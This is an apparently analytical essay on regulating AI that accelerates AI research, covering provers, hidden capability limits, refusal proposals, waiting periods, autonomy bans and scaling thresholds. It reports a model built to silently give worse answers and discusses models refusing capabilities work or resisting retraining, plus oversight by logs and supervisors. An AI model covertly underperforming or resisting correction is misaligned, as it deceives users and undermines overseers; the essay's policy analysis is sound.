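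General models also do well on some harder problem sets. *h1* (2026) reports results for general models in a simple program that lets them check their proofs in Lean and try again. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, solved 43 problems in FATE-X, a set of advanced algebra problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a specialised prover. With the same program, GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight statements that a public collection of conjectures had marked as open.

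Specialised systems still lead on some tests. Axiom Prover ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's system proved 14 of 41 theorems from research papers, while GPT-5.5 proved 7. However, the company chose what to compare, and GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model.

The effects of narrow training are easiest to see in open provers, because researchers know how their developers made them. Letson and colleagues collected 1,000 unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, where mathematicians write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Given 32 attempts at each, Goedel Prover V2 filled 11.3% of the gaps and Gemini 3 Pro filled 20.5%. Gemini 3 Flash filled 30.3% when it could search Lean's library and read error messages over at most 16 rounds. Goedel did relatively better on problems from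 benchmarks and worse on mathematicians' own projects. Letson and colleagues suggest that its developers had trained it mainly on competition problems, using an older version of Lean and whole theorems instead of gaps.

Unfamiliar definitions cause similar trouble for specialised provers. In *TaoBench* (2026), several of them beat much larger general models on problems that used the standard library's definitions, but general models matched or beat them when the same problems used the mathematician Terence Tao's definitions. General models seem better at learning a definition from the text they are given. Research requires this because new work introduces new terms.

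Provers are also bad at judging proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell good formal proofs from bad ones, and specialised provers came last, behind general models. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, scoring 70.1% when it judged proofs one at a time. Provers probably did badly because developers reward them for producing correct proofs and never for finding errors. Evidently, a model can get much better at producing proofs without becoming good at evaluating them.

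Differences in model size complicate all these comparisons. Some of the provers in *ProofGap* (2026) have only 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading general model. Every general model beat every prover at filling in missing steps, by at least 25 percentage points after eight attempts, but some general models did no better than the provers on whole exercises. So part of the disadvantage that seems to come from specialization comes from small size. A company that spent as much on a prover as others spend on general models might get a much better one, but nobody has much reason to try when general models already do the same work for less money.

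### What a prover could contribute to machine learning research

Proving a convergence bound is the only one of the six pieces of work described earlier that a prover could do. Letson and colleagues mention FormalML, a set of gaps in proofs from projects on optimisation and probability theory, the mathematics behind such bounds. A system that accepts only formal statements and returns only proofs can't launch a training run, read a loss curve or choose the next experiment. Even to prove a bound, it would need someone to state the theorem first, which is often the hard part.

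Premise 3 is therefore false, or very nearly false, for formal mathematics. A developer could make a prover ten times better at Lean without giving AI researchers much besides proofs, and proofs have so far done little to improve how anyone trains large models.

However, a product sold as a theorem prover may run on a general model. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists perfect PutnamBench results, including one from a NEAR AI system that runs on DeepSeek V4, a general model that can also write training code. Only the surrounding software makes the product narrow, and its owner could use the same model for research the same day. A rule that exempted "theorem provers" would need to specify whether it covered the product or the weights. If it exempted only models with no other useful skills, mathematicians would be left with something closer to Goedel Prover than to Claude, at least until someone paid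 for a larger specialized model.

Companies also have reasons to extend a successful prover beyond mathematics. Harmonic built its Aristotle system for mathematics and then extended it to verifying programs. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* claims 96.8% on a code verification benchmark and says the company had expected from its early days that strong mathematical reasoning would carry over to software engineering. Verified software is one of the main benefits people hope for from mathematical AI, so a rule that restricted provers to mathematics would block some of the benefits it was meant to protect.

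Mathematics is harder to separate from research ability in general models. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Huan and colleagues, programming improved along with mathematics, and any programming gain is likely to help with research. A developer could train the model by imitation instead and accept damage to other skills, such as following instructions, but a general model that can't follow instructions has lost most of its value.

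### Why coding is harder to isolate

Coding has no equivalent of a prover that reads only formal statements. Epoch AI gives Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, as an example of a narrow coding tool. But machine learning researchers edit code too, usually in the same languages and with the same editor, so Tab would help them about as much as it helps someone building a shop's website.

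The office-work experiment strongly suggests that a developer could not keep a model poor at research code by training it only on websites and databases. If practice at office tasks improves software repair, practice at repairing web servers will almost certainly improve the repair of data loaders, because those two tasks are much more alike. Removing research papers and training code from the model's data might hold it back somewhat, but a model that can read documentation could learn much of what it needed while working.

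Nobody seems to have tested directly whether coding can improve without research ability, although the experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train one copy of an open model only on web and database code, leave another unchanged, and ask both to fix broken data loaders, run learning-rate experiments and answer a few research questions that have no score. If the trained copy improved only at fixing data loaders, the training would have improved the most routine part of research ability but not judgement. If it also improved at the unscored questions, the objection that coding can't improve without research ability would be much stronger than it is now.

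On present evidence, premise 3 is probably true for general-purpose coding if research ability includes assisting people, because better code speeds up the researcher who asks for it. The premise is much less certain for research judgement. The experiments with open-ended tasks suggest that, after a certain point, training on tasks with checkable answers improves judgement little, though these experiments used small models and did not include research tasks. A developer might therefore be able to train a model that programs better but is no better at choosing experiments. Selling that model to AI companies would still help them run the experiments chosen by their own staff faster.

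## Forbidding uses or autonomy instead of skills

A lawmaker could accept that better coding models also help with research, and instead restrict what people use a system for or how much of the research they may hand over to it. Anthropic tried two restrictions on use in 2026, first on its customers and later on itself.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it left the model's general coding ability intact but made it less effective at "requests targeting frontier LLM development". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this phrase from the model's system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and longest stage of training), the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it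 did this because recent models can accelerate their own development.

Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But these terms mostly restrain companies that intend to follow them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break them.

The system card lists three ways to weaken the answers. The simplest is to modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction the customer never sees. Another is to use a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, v. Each layer of a model produces its own list of numbers, h, as the model processes text. Adding v, multiplied by a strength α, changes h to h + αv and pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

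Anthropic also named parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Because the addition is so small, a company can switch it on for one request and off for the next.

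Premise 3 is no obstacle to a restriction like this. The company can use the same weights to give a web developer full capability and a rival's training team reduced capability, as long as it can tell their requests apart.

That is hard to do by subject alone. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand would make about 1,000 mistakes per million requests, more than three times Anthropic's estimate. So the filter had to be extremely accurate or react only to blatant cases. A filter for blatant cases would miss a researcher who asks why eight copies of her model keep drifting apart, because she doesn't need to say what the model is for. A hospital training a model on its own scans could ask the same question.

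### Hidden limits and the developer's exemption

Anthropic did not plan to tell users when the limits took effect. Its cybersecurity and biology safeguards were visible, whereas under these limits Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Secrecy presumably makes a limit harder to evade, since a user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through.

Jonathon Ready wrote about the secrecy in a post headlined "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Willison, who linked to the post, found Anthropic's justification rather like science fiction and disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies". If a model openly refused to help, a researcher would lose an afternoon writing the code herself. If it secretly gave her poor code and her 16-bit training run failed, she might conclude that 16 bits were too few, and could lose the whole project.

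The limits also made outside checks harder. Because of them, Kirgis and colleagues had to leave Anthropic's strongest model out of their NeurIPS trial. To find out how close a model is to doing research by itself, outsiders need to test the abilities that such a rule suppresses.

Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a different objection to the policy, which restricted everyone except Anthropic. He proposed instead that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement at all and would rather spread it widely, but he argued that if the company with the best model says the process should slow down, it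 should start by restricting its own staff.

His rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the leader's model rates 100 and a rival's rates 95. The rival could use the leader's model to build one that rates 102, which would advance the frontier. The former leader could then use that model to build one that rates 104. The rule would slow whichever company was ahead and keep the companies close together, which may be desirable, but they could still overtake each other indefinitely.

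Howard's complaint about the exemption is harder to answer. Anthropic's limits slowed its competitors but did not apply to its own research, so they protected its lead whether or not they made anyone safer. A regulator could avoid this problem by imposing the same limits on every developer's internal use. Willison reports that Anthropic walked the policy back after widespread outrage among researchers, but he does not say whether it dropped the limits or only the secrecy.

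### Models that refuse capabilities research

Some people who discuss AI risk online want AI systems to refuse any work that would make AI more capable, whoever asks, including the developer's own staff. Developers would train models to refuse this work, as they already train them to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent.

One argument for expecting this to work is that present models help to build their replacements rather than improve themselves, and the company retires each model once a better one arrives. A system with its own goals would therefore have a reason to refuse to help, since its successor might not share them.

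That reason would probably weaken just as systems became more dangerous. A system as good at research as the best people might find ways to make itself more capable while keeping its goals roughly intact, for instance by choosing what it trains on next. It would also start with an advantage over a human designer, because the best known methods for building such a system would be the ones that had just produced it.

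Today's models have the opposite limitation. They cannot do AI research alone, so a refusal would mainly deprive people of help. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this help matters. If Claude really refused to assist staff, the company would lose much of its recent acceleration.

It is hard to see who would make Anthropic accept this. A company that trains a refusal into a model can also train a copy without it. If the model's weights are public, users can remove the refusal with modest fine-tuning. A trained refusal might stop a careless employee or a thief who doesn't know how to retrain the model, but it can't bind the developer unless an outsider checks which version its staff use.

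The refusal could also interfere with safety. Developers want to be able to correct a model that turns out to have bad goals by retraining it. A model trained to resist its developer's instructions about AI research might also resist helping with the retraining, particularly if it could not tell whether the purpose was to correct its goals or to make it more capable.

### A waiting period for new models

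In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), quotes a passage in which Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end, AI would build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

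Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would exempt safety work and apply only to frontier companies.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to give people time to study the model, and that Anthropic will still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has judged internal use safe. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the wait, according to The Straits Times'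 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls his company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The proposal avoids one of A Narrow Path's problems. The new model is not allowed to contribute to research at all until the wait is over, so nobody has to decide whether its contribution was "major" or "trivial". The wait also covers assistance, which a ban on full autonomy does not. And it partly answers Howard, since this time the developer restricts itself.

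### How much time a wait would gain

Häggström says he can hardly find words for how inadequate the 14 days are. He calculates that if AI is six generations of Claude away from slipping out of Anthropic's control, the trial would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them s times as fast as the previous one does, they lose only

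w × (1 − 1/s)

days from a wait of w days. With s = 1.25, 14 days of work with the old model achieve as much as 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait costs 2.8 days. Over six generations that is about 17 days. A 90-day wait would cost 18 days per generation, or 45 if each new model doubled the speed of research.

The same calculation weakens a common reason for a company not to wait unless its competitors do. Amodei supports a law requiring the longer wait, but Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will too. Amodei has pointed out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a 90-day wait seems long enough to use up that lead. But if each wait really set a company back only 18 days, one with a three-month lead could wait for several generations before losing it.

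A wait does more if AI progress begins to feed on itself. In the growth model that Ord uses, capability A grows at the rate kAᵖ, because the latest AI systems help to produce the next improvement. Under a wait of w days, only systems at least w days old can help, so the rate becomes

dA/dt = k × A(t − w)ᵖ

With p = 1, a wait slows growth, but growth stays exponential. If capability would double every D days without a wait, a wait of w days lengthens the doubling time to D′ days, where D′ = D × 2^(w/D′). A doubling time of 120 days becomes about 129 days with a 14-day wait, 157 with a 60-day wait and 172 with a 90-day wait.

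With p above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date in the original equation but stays finite in the delayed one. During any stretch of w days, the delayed growth rate depends only on systems that already existed when the stretch began, and their capability is finite. If p = 2, starting capability is 1, and k is set so that the original equation reaches infinity on day 360, then with a 90-day wait from the start, capability on day 360 is about 2.9. It continues to accelerate and is near 47 by day 720.

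These figures overstate the effect, because the model assumes that AI does all the research and that companies would otherwise use each improvement immediately. If Anthropic already spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers rely on it, the 14-day rule may change almost nothing. The equations still give some support to Amodei's claim that a wait would keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", because it would rule out the most extreme kind of acceleration. Growth would still be very fast.

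The time a wait gives for studying each model may matter more than the delay itself. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait. It examined the company's rate of progress rather than the safety of one model, but it is a rough guide to how long outsiders need to form a considered view. Hardly anyone could do comparable work in 14 days.

### Tools, older models and safety work

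A wait depends on distinguishing capabilities research from everything else, and general tooling is the hardest to classify. Anthropic described a good test case to investors before its shares went on sale in November. In a transcript that Willison published, co-founder Tom Brown says Anthropic asked Claude Mythos to make Claude run on AMD's chips, which it had not used before. Such work used to take dozens of engineers months, but Mythos finished in three days with almost no human intervention. Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the chip-level code.

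If a new model did the same on the third day of a wait, it would be hard to say whether Anthropic had broken its rule. Serving more customers is a permitted purpose, but Anthropic both trains and serves Claude on several families of chips. A port made for customers could therefore free other chips for training, or become the basis for training on the new ones. A regulator who judged by purpose would allow the port, while one who judged by effects would also have to forbid better debuggers and faster file storage, because they help researchers too.

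The leak is limited because a tool passes on only some of the help that a model can give. A new model confined to tooling could not advise a researcher on which experiment to run next or what its result meant.

Older models are a larger gap in the rule, because a wait applies only to the newest model. The models behind the acceleration METR measured were already in use, so the rule could slow further acceleration but would not undo what had already happened. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small for any new model to be "significantly" more capable than the last.

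A law requiring a wait after training would also have to define when training ends and cover the copies of a model that developers save along the way. The later copies are nearly as good as the finished model, so a company could use one for research before training officially ended. It could also declare training complete early and keep making small adjustments during the wait.

The exemption for safety work is necessary, because the best available model should be used to find its own faults. But safety work has often made models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, partly to make AI systems do what people intend. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The technique then helped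 make ChatGPT a commercial success.

The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues used to work on alignment failures raise the same difficulty. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better research assistant. If the agents had been scored on coding instead of honesty, the same loop of proposing, training and testing would have been capabilities research.

At present Anthropic decides which side of the line a project falls on. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a developer who uses Claude daily, notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model, or publishes the record. The post also criticizes Amodei by quoting his own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

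Evaluators inside the company are the obvious people to do the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them employee-like access, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding some of it, largely to protect their intellectual property.

Evaluators with enough access could measure the share of computing power that goes to work labelled as safety. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power it uses for research and development had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If the share that staff labelled as safety rose to 40% in every waiting period and fell back afterwards, evaluators would have a reason to read those projects closely. Some increase would be innocent, since safety research is one of the few kinds of research the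 new model may do during the wait.

It is unclear whether Anthropic would support a binding version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but expects the company to oppose strong legislation in practice, Common Dreams (2026) reports. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

### Bans on full autonomy

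Yoshua Bengio would ban AI systems from improving AI without any human involvement, and so would Ro Khanna's planned bill, on one reading. Such a ban would only require that people take part when a company uses a model for this work, however good the model is at coding, mathematics or even research judgement.

A ban on fully autonomous AI research would have forbidden nothing at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Reporter.gr, the company said in September that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any of the company's research, even the 26% of the work that Claude "leads". The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came mainly from AI that assists people, so preventing that kind of speed-up would require a different rule.

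Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's whole plan. He told TechCrunch (as reprinted by Common Dreams) that although the plan is against full self-improvement, it would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

A ban on full autonomy addresses another danger, that nobody will understand the newest systems or be able to stop them. A company can move twice as fast and still have staff who know what changed in each training run. Once AI systems choose, make and evaluate the changes, the staff may learn about a mistake only after several generations of models have inherited it.

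Human involvement also limits speed, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. If people must do a share h of the original work on each model at their usual pace, development can be at most 1/h times as fast. This ceiling is 10x if h is 10% and 100x if h is 1%, and it disappears if h is zero. Going from very little human work to none therefore matters a great deal, but almost nobody would find a 100x ceiling reassuring. A ban that requires only some human involvement lets the company choose h.

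Companies could also comply with the ban only on paper. According to Reporter.gr, about 30,000 agents do research and engineering at Anthropic. Suppose 1,500 employees supervise 20 agents each, and every agent reports a result once an hour. In an eight-hour day, each employee receives 160 reports and has three minutes for each if she does nothing else. She might simply approve them all, and a regulator would still find a human signature on every decision.

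A better test would be how often people change something. OpenAI's staff still had to intervene in many of their agents' longer tasks, which suggests that the supervision there was real. If interventions became very rare, the agents might have become very reliable, or the supervisors might have stopped reading. An inspector could tell which by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the supervisors caught.

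The strongest practical reason to pass an autonomy ban soon is that it would disrupt almost nothing while no company claims to run a fully automated laboratory. A company that depended on one for revenue would fight the ban much harder. But politicians might pass the ban and consider the problem solved. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, similarly fear that approving models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

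### How the Chemical Weapons Convention limits uses

International law already bans some chemicals according to their intended use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but German troops also released it against soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Industry needs such chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not ban them outright. It defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

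The condition about quantity means that inspectors do not have to judge anyone's intentions. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes and also an ingredient of mustard gas. Governments must declare any plant that produces, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it a year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can routinely inspect plants that exceed ten tonnes. If an ink factory began the year with 3 tonnes, bought 40 and has 5 left, it must have used 38. If the ink it sold contains only 30, the managers have to account for the other 8.

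The limits vary with how useful a chemical is in civilian life. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a country may hold no more than one tonne of it and similar agents in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Plastics manufacturers need phosgene in bulk, so a plant is subject to inspection only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose.

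Inspections have worked better on industry than on governments determined to cheat. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 28 years. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017.

### What inspectors could count in AI research

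The nearest equivalent to tonnes is computing time. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available during a 14-day wait. If its records showed 20 million used for serving customers, 11 million for work with older models and 1 million for safety research with the new one, inspectors would ask about the missing 1.6 million, as they would about the missing thiodiglycol.

The comparison begins to fail because small quantities can matter in AI research. Eight tonnes of thiodiglycol is a lot, but a chemist's few grams would not worry anyone. By contrast, the automated researchers described earlier could make 150 training runs in about 75 chip-hours, so 1.6 million chip-hours would cover more than 20,000 such searches. A new model could suggest a better training method in a single reply, which would use even less computing and would not show up in any balance of chip-hours.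 Inspectors could more easily stop a company from testing the idea at full scale during the wait than from having it, because large tests are much easier to detect.

For that reason, inspectors would need records of what the restricted model did as well as how long it ran. They could read a random sample of its jobs. If a share f of all its jobs broke the rule, a sample of n would include at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of jobs broke the rule, a sample of 300 would be enough to find a violation 95% of the time, if the inspectors recognised it. The sample would contain many jobs like the AMD port, and honest inspectors could disagree about whether those broke the rule. The records would also have to be complete, and a copy of the model running on unregistered chips would leave no records.

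Chemical companies worry about trade secrets too, and the Convention lets a site protect them during a short-notice inspection. Managers may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off their computers, but inspectors can still take samples from a pipe. That compromise would not work in an AI laboratory, where almost all the evidence is on the computers. A law that relied on inspection would have to give inspectors the right to read, inside the company, the kind of material Anthropic redacted from METR's report, even if they could never publish or copy it.

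## Limiting how fast AI may speed up AI research

A rule about pace lets both coding skill and research ability improve, and takes effect only once AI has sped up AI development by a set amount. Applying it therefore doesn't require anyone to separate the two. Three leading companies have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its own threshold.

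### What the companies' thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI research that the company can reach in two ways. One depends on what its models can do, and the other on how fast they are improving. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 make a similar division:

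| Company | Skill: what a model can do | Effect: how fast progress is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research or engineering |
| OpenAI (its "Critical" level) | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
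| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", defined by both a model's skill and its effect. Compared with 2024, a model at this level must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The skill thresholds in the table all describe AI that can replace researchers. A coding assistant could greatly speed up a company's work without coming close to any of them, so it would trigger only a threshold based on effect or one like OpenAI's High level.

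In March 2025, Anthropic also had a lower skill threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, which it listed separately from a dramatic acceleration of progress. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this threshold, and admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The current policy has no such threshold.

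To meet the current test of pace, progress in overall capabilities must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate the company sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

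"Double" the rate means two years' progress in one year, with each year's gains multiplied together. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. A company moving at double the rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic clarified in April, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous, that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to count as double.

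In July Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in progress. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old rate because good ideas were running out, but AI kept it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with no AI, but progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might go on cancelling out. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

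None of these thresholds limits how fast AI may speed up AI research. When Anthropic reaches its threshold, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test Claude's alignment systematically. It will also publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition seems unlikely to be met. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is stricter on this point. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

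### From "well short" to "met"

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. It described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

The second remark matters for the objection because better engineering was already moving Anthropic towards a threshold for AI research that could be reached without any improvement in research judgement. A rule about pace therefore permits coding gains only until they speed up progress too much by themselves.

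Thezvi notes that the estimates rose quickly in the autumn, from at least 1.5x in September's system card for Opus 5.5 to METR's 1.9x in November. These figures measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause.

On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She had no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report. In her view, the test of pace was met because METR found that progress had roughly doubled, and the test of cause was met because METR found that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration.

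Anthropic's first response was cautious. Chan and Huamani report that McCandlish, the co-founder who had defended the redactions, promised a report on the company's pace that would include "where we stand against our Responsible Scaling Policy". On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

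The next day, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had determined it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

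So Anthropic ended up agreeing with Cotra that it had met the threshold, but she thought the doubling had already happened, while Anthropic expected it to happen. Either is enough under the policy, which applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

Several of Anthropic's promises, including the promise to delay if it is far ahead, depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic says the threshold has been met but has not named a model that crosses it, so it is unclear which models these promises cover. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

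Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders also acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, especially when AI was driving that growth.

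### Twice as fast as what?

Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress without significant AI help, which could have been higher than the rate in that period.

Comparing the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI is an even stricter test. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not counting the help AI already gave during the baseline period. If AI causes 80% of the speedup, as METR estimates, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

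Anthropic may not have intended this reading of the policy, though it is the most literal one. If progress had to be double what it would be without AI, AI would account for the whole doubling, so there would be little point in asking separately whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

People with better access to the evidence were also unsure. Zinner reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. On the public evidence, Cotra's claim that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold is reasonable but unproven. Anthropic's claim that it will soon do so is easier to believe, because the estimates were close to 2x and rising.

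### Acceleration shows up late

A company can measure an acceleration only after the research behind it has produced better models. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a benchmark index, each score could be off by about 2 points, and the pace then doubles. Two months later, the newest model should be 2.5 points above the old trend, a gap that measurement error could easily explain. After four months the gap is 5 points, which is harder to attribute to error.

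If models also take three months to finish and test after the research is done, the company notices the doubling about seven months late. By then it has made as much progress as it would have made in fourteen months at the old rate. A regulator who waited for published models would notice even later.

In its first filing for the share sale, in October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that it had already been late to recognise one. OpenAI describes the test of pace in its own framework as a "lagging indicator".

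Anthropic's policy deals with the delay by letting the company act on what it expects. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning but harder for anyone else to check. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name those models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. A company could just as easily use private forecasts to conclude that it had not reached a threshold.

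In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended publishing evidence that would give earlier warning than the staff survey. The share of research tasks that AI completes without help might serve as such evidence, but nobody has established how large a share corresponds to a doubling of progress.

### Separating AI from chips, staff and good ideas

Suppose a company's progress doubles in a year when it also hires 2,000 people and buys twice as many chips. Anyone applying a rule about AI's contribution has to determine how much of the change AI caused.

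Computing power is the easiest part of AI progress to separate out. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a danger threshold for AI that could make software progress three times as fast. For example, if the computing power needed to train an equally good model had been halving every 12 months, it would halve every 4 months at the threshold. Growth in the number of chips used for training does not count towards the threshold, although more chips for experiments could still speed up the software work.

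This threshold is very close to Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, software and computing power each contribute a factor of 3. Tripling the rate of software progress raises its contribution to 3³, or 27, which multiplied by the 3 from computing power is again 81. So if the two normally contribute equally, tripling the rate of software progress doubles the rate of overall progress. Cotra, using her own assumptions, estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.

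Forethought's early warning is triggered when software progress is observed to have doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. By the same arithmetic, that is an overall speed-up of 1.5x, the figure Anthropic gave in September. METR's 1.9x would mean software progress 2.8 times as fast. Anthropic would then have gone from the early warning almost to the danger threshold in two months, although some of that change came from counting models it had not released. Forethought notes that if progress accelerates very suddenly, there will be little time between the warning and the threshold.

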